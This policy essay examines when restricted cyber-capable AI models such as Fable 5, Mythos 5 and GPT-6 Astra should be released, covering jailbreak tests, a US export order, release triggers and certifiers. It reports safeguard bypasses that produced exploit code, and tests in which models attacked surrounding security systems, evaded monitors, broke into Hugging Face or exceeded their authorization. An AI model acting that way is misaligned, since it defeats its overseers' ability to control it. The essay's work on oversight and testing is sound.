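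AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5. Within a few hours, its testers got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI was still working on this when the model came out. It cautioned that the testing had required new methods, so the time it took doesn't show how Fable 5 compares with other models.

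Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This is compatible with AISI's result, since the known jailbreaks no longer worked but experts soon found a new one. AISI's result is better evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic didn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

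Anthropic announced no numerical pass mark for any of these tests. The nearest equivalent in the system card's account of cyber safeguards is an expectation that the classifiers would withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Whether Fable 5 met that expectation depends on what counts as defeating the classifiers. AISI got its first forbidden answers within hours, but after more than two days it had not found a universal jailbreak for long tasks.

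### What an unsuccessful attack proves

A bug bounty without a universal jailbreak puts a limit on how easy one is to find. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours is

e^(−rT).

If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours falls to 5% when rT is about 3. After 1,000 hours without a success, we can be 95% confident that r is below 3 in 1,000, or one jailbreak per 333 hours, which is about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $150 an hour, that work would cost about $50,000, so the bounty doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak that a criminal gang could afford to find.

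Even this limit assumes that attackers are no more skilled than the participants, and that Opus 4.8 with borrowed safeguards is as hard to defeat as Fable 5. It also applies only to one version of the safeguards on one date.

A successful attack is firmer evidence, but its importance depends on what the attacker gained. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. According to Digital Today, the test took about six hours. GPT-5.5 was nonetheless a public model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best-protected models now take longer and more sophisticated attacks to jailbreak for some kinds of request, but still have weaknesses. Safeguards have therefore never had to be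 unbreakable to count as strong enough. Anthropic's stated goal for Fable 5 was to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

### The June order

Three days after the launch, the US government overruled Anthropic's judgment. The sequence was as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners |
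| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 to return to a small group of defenders |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order was an export control, and it covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off all access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. An analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

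The government cited national security as its reason. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter contained no details. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared people could get around the guardrails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

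Anthropic replied that no provider could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It wrote that if the government applied the same standard to every provider, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic also argued that the bypass had given the researchers nothing they couldn't get from other models. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

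If that is right, the bypass barely changed what attackers could do, and recalling the model was disproportionate. Anthropic had an interest in making this claim because it wanted the model back in use, but others can check it by running the same tasks on public models. The government had some reason for caution, since a harmless bypass can be the first sign of a worse one. But it published no standard, so outsiders couldn't tell what Anthropic had to fix.

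Access to Mythos 5 returned before access to Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if the concern was about classifiers, because the government could rely on the identity of a few approved organisations instead. Fortune reported that the 26 June letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. Four days later the government lifted the remaining controls, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

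By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the reversal to the added safeguards. However, Anthropic reported that the government's testers at CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Other developers can therefore learn little from the episode about how strong safeguards have to be.

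### OpenAI's decision on Astra

More of OpenAI's delay came before release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on the model where that work didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and expanded its safeguard tests. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it released Astra to the public.

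OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard in its Preparedness Framework. Its main published figure was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't say what rate would have been too low for release.

The 91.5% refusal rate is hard to interpret by itself. An attacker can try again, so if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, Astra would withstand ten attempts only 41% of the time. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its jailbreak tests target the main model without the classifiers that protect the public version. The complete system should be considerably harder to defeat, but how much harder can't be calculated from the refusal rate, because an attack that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past a classifier.

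Another test in the system card is closer to a suitable trigger for ending the defender-only period. OpenAI gives an automated attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. A rule could require the same test on the complete public system, with as many attempts as a real attacker could make.

OpenAI withheld some cyber functions from the public, and Fortune (2026) reported that their first testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI expected the public safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that these safeguards would stop some legitimate defensive work. The result was much the same as Anthropic's in this respect.

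OpenAI had to guard against the model's own actions as well as its users'. In tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. A trigger that counts only malicious users would leave out attacks the model starts on its own, so the tests should cover those too.

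### A criterion that outsiders could check

To judge whether safeguards are strong enough, an outsider needs to know how much effort it takes to defeat them, how quickly the developer notices when someone does, and how much legitimate work they block.

The cost and the speed belong together. If finding a universal jailbreak costs C, and the developer shuts it down after T days of use, the attacker pays

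C / T

for each day of access. With C at $50,000 and T at 25 days, that is $2,000 a day. If the developer needs only two days, it is $25,000. Faster detection can therefore deter attackers as much as stronger classifiers do. The formula has limits, because ten gangs could split the price, and an exploit that someone builds on the first day still works after the developer closes the account.

A tester should measure C, the cost of jailbreaking the model, using skilled people who have the same access as customers, and should count computing costs as well as wages. The minimum acceptable cost can fall as open-weight models improve, since fewer attackers will pay for a jailbreak when they can download a similar model.

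To respond quickly to new jailbreaks, OpenAI has a team that investigates them around the clock, and Anthropic monitors the channels through which researchers report them around the clock. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread across many requests. But detecting an attacker who uses an unreported jailbreak is harder than responding to a report, and neither company's launch announcement gave a typical detection time.

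Safeguards can activate in a small share of all sessions and still block most legitimate security work. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions. That figure covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as cyber requests, and most users never ask about security. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 sessions are legitimate security work, and that the classifiers block 15 of those and 10 of the rest. The classifiers would then activate in 2.5% of all sessions but block 75% of the legitimate security sessions. A useful figure would be the share of legitimate security requests that the classifiers block, reported separately for each kind of work.

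A rule for releasing a cyber function could combine these measures as follows, with thresholds that are only examples:

- Five outside teams each get $100,000, four weeks and the access of an ordinary customer, and none finds a universal jailbreak.
- The developer secretly turns off blocking for 20 accounts, which auditors use to simulate attacks. Its monitoring staff, who don't know which accounts these are, close at least 18 within 24 hours.
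- On a named set of legitimate security tasks, the public version completes at least 80% as many as the restricted version.

If half of all such teams could find a universal jailbreak, all five would fail to find one only about 3% of the time, so safeguards that weak would rarely meet the first requirement. The second requirement is less precise, because closing 18 of 20 accounts is compatible with a true closure rate from about 68% to 99%. A stricter rule would need more accounts.

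### When the developer marks its own test

Both companies ran most of the published tests themselves and decided whether the results were good enough. Outside testers don't fully solve this problem if the developer chooses their tasks and judges their findings. During tests of Fable 5.1, for example, the security firm Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the records and concluded that one was permitted work and that the other ten used only requests its policy allowed. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, but only with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic may be right, but someone else should make that judgment.

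A developer can also improve its test scores by changing what counts as misuse. Fable 5.1 lets anyone use it to look for flaws in source code, so getting it to do this doesn't count as a jailbreak. There are good reasons for this policy change, but it makes scores from before and after hard to compare. The rule should set the list of forbidden results before testing starts.

The wording of the claim can also change. In June, Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but in September its main claim for Fable 5.1 was that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" universal jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale bases severity partly on how easily attackers can discover a method, so a universal jailbreak that took specialists months to find could rate below critical, even though a foreign intelligence service might find it and keep it secret.

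The simplest way to pass a safety test is to block nearly everything. Requiring the public version to complete most legitimate tasks prevents this. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 built a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Fable 5 routes such requests to Opus 4.8, so a defender who needs to prove that a flaw is dangerous would succeed about a tenth as often as with the restricted model, Mythos 5. Routing these requests to a weaker model was a reasonable way to release the rest of Fable 5 quickly, but a developer shouldn't count it as releasing the cyber capability.

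### Demanding perfect resistance

A standard can also fail by being too strict for any safeguard to meet. No number of failed attacks can prove that a jailbreak doesn't exist, and people will keep inventing new ones. If any bypass is enough to block release, the restriction becomes permanent. The June order came close to setting this standard, because one narrow bypass was apparently enough to take a public model away from everyone.

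A better rule would measure what a bypass adds to the tools attackers already have. Anthropic's draft scale does this well. It rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, and one that provides no new capability gets 0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate 0 today. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon findings were accurate, that bypass should have rated 0 as well.

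The rule could delay release only for jailbreaks that someone other than the developer rates above a stated severity. It could also require a new test within a fixed time after each fix. Without these limits, a company could cite every minor jailbreak as a reason to keep its restriction for another month.

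## Writing one rule: combining triggers, checking them and allowing for reversal

No trigger is good enough on its own. A date can arrive before maintainers have patched much, and a backlog can keep growing for years. Rule writers will therefore want several triggers, and how they combine them can matter more than where they set each threshold.

### "All", "any" and "at least three"

Suppose that each of the five triggers has an 80% chance of firing within a year, and a 10% chance of firing far too early because somebody measured badly or cheated. Suppose also that the triggers are independent. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the joining word matters:

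| The period ends when | Chance that it ends within a year | Chance that mistakes end it far too early |
|---|---|---|
| All five triggers have fired | 33% | 0.001% |
| Any one has fired | 99.97% | 41% |
| At least three have fired | 94% | 0.9% |

An "all" rule, which requires all five triggers, almost never allows release by mistake, but two times out of three it still hasn't allowed release after a year. In practice the chance of release could be zero until somebody runs the repeated attack tests that the exploitability trigger needs, which nobody has done yet. An "any" rule requires only one trigger, so it is only as reliable as the trigger that is easiest to meet or fake.

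A three-out-of-five rule treats the triggers as if they all measured the same thing, so it can end the period too late or too early. If an open-weight model already gives attackers the same skill at building exploits, restricting that skill achieves little, even if the other four triggers haven't fired. Three triggers would have fired if the date had passed, the safeguards were strong and maintainers had fixed the listed flaws. But the safeguards would have met their trigger by blocking the same functions that ending the period would release.

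The rule should combine the triggers according to what each one can show. Parity can be enough by itself, but only for the function on which the open-weight model has caught up. The backlog and exploitability triggers should both be met before the public can use the model to build exploits. A short list of unfixed flaws may only mean that the model has found everything it can, and a few critical flaws may remain unfixed even when the median cost of attack is high. Strong safeguards justify a separate decision to release the model to the public with its hacking functions blocked. The date limits how long the other conditions can take to be met.

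### A latest date that someone can extend

If the rule sets a latest date for ending the restriction, the restriction lapses by default, so the people who want to wait have to make their case. Without that date, it continues by default, and anyone who wants it to end has to show that release is safe, even though the developer holds most of the evidence.

A right to extend the date avoids a forced release in the middle of a crisis, but using it should take some effort. Anyone requesting an extension should estimate how much harm the release would add to what attackers can already do with open-weight models. They should also name the work that defenders would finish in the extra time, and say whether defenders finished the work named in the previous request. "Many flaws remain unpatched" shouldn't qualify as a reason, but "six of the forty listed products have patches in testing, which their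 makers will ship by 1 March" might.

Repeated ninety-day extensions can still add up to a permanent restriction. A hard cap would prevent this in principle, but few people would believe that a developer would release a dangerous function just because it had run out of extensions. A more credible rule allows a fixed number of extensions, after which the developer must either release the function or publicly announce that the restriction is now permanent and explain why.

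In its April announcement, Anthropic wrote that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months. If both are true, other models will catch up long before defenders finish. The latest date for ending the defender-only period should therefore depend mainly on how soon other models are likely to catch up.

### How the United States stopped degrading GPS

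The US government once used a combined rule to end a similar restriction. Until 2000, its military deliberately added errors to the public GPS signal, a practice called Selective Availability, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. Approved military users got the accurate signal. The government worried that precise positioning helps people aim missiles as well as steer ships.

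In March 1996, President Clinton's GPS policy stated that the government intended to end the practice within a decade, in a way that gave the armed forces enough time to prepare. From 2000, the president would decide every year whether to continue it. Before each decision, the Secretary of Defense would provide an assessment and a recommendation, in cooperation with the Secretary of Transportation, the Director of Central Intelligence and others. The policy combined a time limit, a condition and a regular review by a named person.

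Clinton ended the practice on 1 May 2000, in the first year of reviews and about six years before the limit. He cited threat assessments that found this would have minimal impact on national security, and noted that the military could now deny the signal in a chosen region. Civilians had meanwhile learned to correct the errors using ground stations at known positions, so the restriction achieved less than it once had.

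The precedent supports the yearly review more strongly than the outer limit. "Within a decade" stated an intention, and the policy would not have forced a president to stop adding errors in 2006. The decision was also easy to reverse, because the satellites could still add errors. The government did not announce until 2007 that it would buy new satellites without that feature. An AI developer has less room for mistakes, but it could adopt the same duty to reconsider at fixed intervals, with advice from people on both sides of the question.

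### A sample rule

OpenAI planned to open Astra's restricted cyber functions in stages. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that a small group of "alpha testers" would get access first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue once OpenAI was confident that the model had "the right calibration". OpenAI published no test for calibration, and even the last stage required vetting. The rule below sets a test or a date for every stage and ends with public access. Its numbers are only examples. "The certifier" is an outside body that the developer names before the defender-only period begins.

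1. The rule covers two functions of one stored version of the model, finding flaws and building exploits. Anything that a later model adds gets its own clock.
2. Day 0 is the day the first outside partner gets access. The certifier publishes the list of software that counts. On day 60 the developer closes the list of serious flaws found in that software and publishes a fingerprint of each.
3. Stage 1 begins on day 0. Selected organisations that make or run critical software can use both functions.
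4. Stage 2 begins on day 60. Anyone who passes an identity check and describes their security work can use the model to find flaws. Organisations can apply to build exploits.
5. Stage 3 lets any customer find flaws. It begins when an open-weight model reaches parity at finding flaws, when maintainers have fixed every critical flaw on the list and 90% of the rest, or on day 180, whichever comes first.
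6. Stage 4 lets any customer build exploits, and ends the defender-only period. It begins when an open-weight model reaches parity at building exploits, when maintainers have fixed the list as in clause 5 and the cost of attacking a sample of software has passed an agreed threshold, or on day 365, whichever comes first.
7. If parity or repairs open a stage, the developer has 45 days after the certifier's announcement to prepare the public version. The dates in clauses 5 and 6 already allow for this work.
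8. Anyone, including a government, can ask to postpone a stage by publishing evidence at least 30 days before it begins. The certifier can grant 90 days at a time, at most twice for each stage. After that, the developer opens the stage or declares the restriction permanent.
9. A stage counts as open only if the public version completes at least 80% as many of a named set of legitimate tasks as the restricted version, at the same price.
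10. The developer can release the model with both functions blocked at any time, if outside testers confirm that the safeguards are strong enough. This opens no stage.
11. The developer, the certifier or a government can suspend a function for 14 days on reasonable suspicion. Only the certifier can extend the suspension, and only on published evidence.

Stage 2 depends only on the date, because vetted users add little danger and wider access reduces the harm the restriction does. Sixty days is probably realistic, since OpenAI announced in April, one week after the Glasswing launch, that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individual defenders.

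Clause 5 relies only on the backlog because, once maintainers have fixed the listed flaws, a stranger who searches the same software with the same model will mostly find flaws that are already fixed. Clause 6 requires more because a working exploit does more damage than a report of a flaw.

The 365-day limit is the easiest part of the rule to criticize, because exploit-building could become public even if no open-weight model had caught up and software was no more secure than before. With two extensions, the decision would come by day 545. A developer that finds this unacceptable can choose a longer limit, but if it would never allow public access, it should declare the restriction permanent from the start.

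### What each rule would have done in 2026

The table below applies the candidates to Mythos Preview. It counts from the announcement on 7 April, although some partners had access several weeks earlier. "Capability" means a general release of the cyber capability, and "model" means a general release of the model with that capability blocked.

| Rule | When it would have fired | Day | What it would have released |
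|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, as Anthropic judged them | 9 June; reversed on 12 June; restored on 1 July | 63 | Model |
| Parity at finding flaws | 16 June at the earliest | 70 | Capability, for finding flaws only |
| 90-day limit | 6 July | 90 | Capability |
| Parity at building exploits | About the end of August at the earliest | About 146 | Capability, for building exploits only |
| 180-day limit | 4 October | 180 | Capability |
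| Backlog, with a frozen list | Not yet; about the end of February 2027 at best | About 325 | Capability |
| Backlog, with an open queue | Not yet, and the queue was still growing in November | None | Capability, if ever |
| Exploitability | Not yet; nobody has run the test | None | Capability, if ever |
| All five triggers | Not yet | None | Capability, if ever |
| Any one trigger | 9 June | 63 | Unclear from the wording |
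| The sample rule, Stage 2 | 6 June | 60 | Verified access |
| The sample rule, Stage 3 | 4 October at the latest | 180 | Capability, for finding flaws only |
| The sample rule, Stage 4 | 7 April 2027 at the latest, unless extended | 365 | Capability, for building exploits |

The "any one" row shows the risk of defining "release" loosely. Anthropic declared its safeguards ready on 9 June because they blocked nearly all cyber requests. If a rule had said only that "release" follows when any trigger fires, that evidence would have justified letting the public build exploits, which the safeguards existed to prevent.

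A 90-day limit would have ended the defender-only period at an awkward moment. Anthropic had promised a public report on Glasswing within 90 days, so the first full account of whether the head start was working could have come out on the day the period ended. Fable 5 had been back for only five days after the June order, and OpenAI was still limiting GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. Anthropic would very likely have withheld a model's full hacking ability from the public that week, whatever date it had announced in April.

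The 180-day limit fell in October, two days before Anthropic opened its three tiers of vetted access. Maintainers had patched only a small share of the reported flaws by then, but a model close to Mythos Preview at building exploits had been free to download for about a month. The case for ending the restriction then rested mostly on parity, and the 180-day limit would have given the right date partly by luck.

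Under the sample rule, individual researchers could have applied to use a Mythos model from 6 June, but they actually had to wait until 6 October. Stage 3 would have begun on 14 September if the certifier had confirmed by the end of July that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws, and on 4 October otherwise. Anthropic was slightly ahead of this schedule for source code, since anyone could use Fable 5.1 to search it for flaws by 1 September.

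The timing of Stage 4 depends on GLM-5.3. If the certifier had confirmed by the end of October that the model had reached parity at building exploits, any customer could build exploits with the April capability from 15 December 2026. If the certifier had decided that the model's cheating in tests made the result unreliable, the restriction could last until April 2027, or until October 2027 with both extensions.

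### Who could certify

Each possible certifier has reasons to want an early end and reasons to want a late one:

| Certifier | Why it might prefer an early end | Why it might prefer a late end |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | More customers, and fear that a rival will release first | Higher prices for restricted access, and less blame for attacks |
| Paid outside testers | A developer that wants to release will hire lenient testers again | Every further round of tests is another contract |
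| Government institutes | Pressure to help the country's AI companies | Agencies keep privileged access, and voters punish disasters |
| A court or regulator | Lobbying, and reluctance to stop a lawful business | Fear of blame for harm that it allowed |
| An independent body | Members without access want it | Members with access keep an advantage, and the body keeps its purpose |

#### The developer

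The developer knows its model best. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision. But those leaders have money at stake, because OpenAI, according to Forlini, regards sales for defensive security as a critical revenue stream.

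Companies sometimes decide against their own short-term interest. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. In September, OpenAI dropped a planned successor to Astra that "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to Parks's *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (2026). These decisions probably cost OpenAI money, so its internal standards do affect what it does. But the company wrote the standards, judged the results and could have changed either.

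In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. The company also began to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A safety case would be a good format for the evidence behind Stage 4, because critics could point to the exact step that fails. They could do this only if the developer published most of the safety case, but the developer could give the details of unpatched flaws to the certifier in confidence.

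#### Paid outside testers

Outside testers are less tied to the product than the developer's staff, but they still need clients. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the draft requires third-party evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but sets no standards for the evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects these evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

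The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in July, does set requirements for evaluators. OpenAI has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for auditors. Licensing would keep out the worst firms, but a licensed firm would still feel pressure to please the developer in order to be hired again. The sample rule could reduce that pressure by having the developer pay a fixed fee in advance and letting the certifier choose the testers. A tester should also get the same fee whether the period ends or continues.

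#### Government institutes

CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain have tested unrestricted models, don't depend on developers' fees and may know from intelligence agencies what attackers are doing. But their governments have mixed motives. President Trump declared in the opening of Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). Yet the US government was among the first users of Astra's full cyber functions, and an agency that breaks into foreign networks could lose an advantage when everyone else gets the same tool.

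Trump's executive order created a voluntary review. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Mondaq reports that the government had earlier considered 90 days, and that companies may find it risky to decline the review. The review therefore comes before a defender-only period begins. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval, and neither law firm's summary mentions a test for ending the restricted access.

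GPT-5.6 shows how unclear the result can be. In late June, the government asked OpenAI to limit the model to approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials were concerned about its "Mythos-like" capability, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved it. After CAISI tested the model further, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who said that the administration had given a green light, and a White House official who replied that "no such permission is required or granted". Outsiders did not learn whether there was a standard for the model to meet or, if so, what it was.

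Astra went through a similar review before its launch on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that organisations in Daybreak got it first, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), the details of the voluntary framework aren't public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had asked for no changes. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) calls this assurance weaker than it sounds, because the launch didn't need government approval. It adds that the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models the framework covers. An institute could certify a trigger properly only if it published the test and the result.

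#### A court or regulator

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block models, but only through a court. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

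This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to wait. The sample rule does so only after its latest dates, but the draft does so from the first day, when the developer knows far more about the model than the government does. The threshold also fits hacking poorly. Two thousand ransomware attacks that cost $500,000 each add up to $1 billion, but each one falls far below that. A court might not add them together, or might not accept that the total was imminent.

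Hashim makes a broader objection, arguing that the draft could make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model, because it would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after the backlash.

The company has reason to want a judge involved, because in June the Commerce Department removed its models from the market with a letter that contained no details. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported a government power to restrict dangerous technology but found the stated concern vague. A fair procedure probably lies between the letter and the draft bill. The government could suspend a function at once if it gave written reasons,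 but would need a court's agreement to extend the suspension beyond a couple of weeks.

#### An independent body

In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might be the ideal place to continue large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing in the medium term. It didn't mention having that body certify when a restriction should end. In October, Anthropic was still running the access programme itself.

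Such a body could still be the best certifier if its members include people who lose from a long restriction as well as people who gain from one. A board drawn only from Glasswing's launch partners would be a poor choice, because they already have access. Independent researchers, small security firms, hospitals and volunteer maintainers should have seats too. The body's budget should be fixed, regardless of how long the restriction lasts.

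Government institutes could run the parity and exploitability tests, since they already have the equipment and access. The independent body would compare their results with the thresholds in the rule, and a court would hear challenges. This split would keep the institutes from deciding the date and whoever announces it from adjusting the measurements.

### Taking a release back

A mistaken release does less damage if the developer can reverse it, which is possible only while the developer hosts the model:

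| What someone might want to withdraw | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| One user's access | Yes | No |
| One function, for everyone | Yes | No |
| The whole model | Yes | Only from the developer's own service |
| Exploits that users have already built | No | No |
| Other models that people trained on its answers | No | No |

A release under any of these triggers should therefore mean access to a hosted model. Publishing the weights needs a separate, much stricter rule.

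How quickly a developer can reverse a release affects how sure it has to be beforehand. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a release would turn out to be harmful, and that one more month of testing would settle the question. If the release is in fact safe, that month of waiting costs 30, so waiting has an expected cost of 0.8 × 30 = 24. If the release is harmful, each month until the reversal causes 60 in direct harm and another 50 in lasting harm from exploits that attackers keep. The expected cost of releasing now is

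0.2 × (60 + 50) × T = 22 × T,

where T is the number of months until the developer notices and reverses the release. If T is two months, releasing now costs 44 and the developer should test first. If T is one month, it costs 22, slightly less than waiting. With these invented numbers, a developer that needs more than about five weeks to notice its mistake should wait.

Noticing a problem usually takes longer than responding to it. Forlini reports that OpenAI learned of its models' break-in at Hugging Face only a week after it happened. OpenAI has since tightened its internal monitoring. Its August post describes a system meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used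 by the activity being monitored.

Clause 11 applies the same idea over a longer period. Suspicion is enough to suspend a function for two weeks, because losing it for that long does little harm compared with a spreading attack. The function then returns unless someone has published evidence against it. Under this clause, the June suspension of Fable 5 would have expired on 26 June unless the certifier had extended it.

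#### Withdrawing as little as possible

The June order was a blunt reversal because it took the models away from defenders as well as the public. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department stretched export law to cover the mere use of a model. The wider legal position is also uncertain. MeriTalk reports that in a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, while an appeals court in Washington declined to halt the restrictions.

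A developer can restrict access without withdrawing the whole model. According to its *Safety overview*, OpenAI trained Astra to be able to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A developer that suspects one customer can restrict that customer first. If many accounts misuse the same function, it can block that function for the public and keep it available to verified users. It should withdraw the whole model only if it can't separate the dangerous function from the rest.

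Even a narrow block affects other people. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop tasks unrelated to security. A suspension should therefore come with a count of the legitimate requests it blocks.

#### What should reopen a restriction

The best evidence for reopening a restriction is an attack that investigators have traced to the public function and that attackers couldn't have carried out with an open-weight model. The developer's logs can help trace the attack, and a tester can check whether an open-weight model would have been enough by giving one the same task and budget.

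A restriction should also return if the evidence for ending it turns out to be wrong. For example, testers might discover that an open-weight model reached parity by cheating, or an auditor might find that a fifth of the flaws reported as fixed can still be exploited. Another good reason to restore the restriction would be a new technique that makes exploits ten times cheaper to produce with the released function, unless it works equally well on models that anyone can download.

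Other events would get news coverage but wouldn't justify a reversal. A general rise in attacks doesn't show which tools the attackers used. A stronger model has its own clock under clause 1, so its launch isn't evidence about the older capability. A narrow jailbreak, like the one behind the June order, would justify suspending access for more than two weeks only if it gave attackers something they didn't already have.

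European law already fits this stage better than the American review. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model on the market if its scientific panel raises an alert or the developer's documentation is inadequate. The Next Web notes that the Commission can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or to its source code. These powers can't delay a launch, but they could help an outsider decide whether a suspension should continue.

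A suspension should pause the clock for that function without resetting it. If a developer withdraws exploit-building on day 400 and fixes the problem in 20 days, the public should get the function back on day 420. If the clock reset instead, a single incident could start another year of restriction, and anyone who wanted to make the restriction permanent would need only one incident a year.
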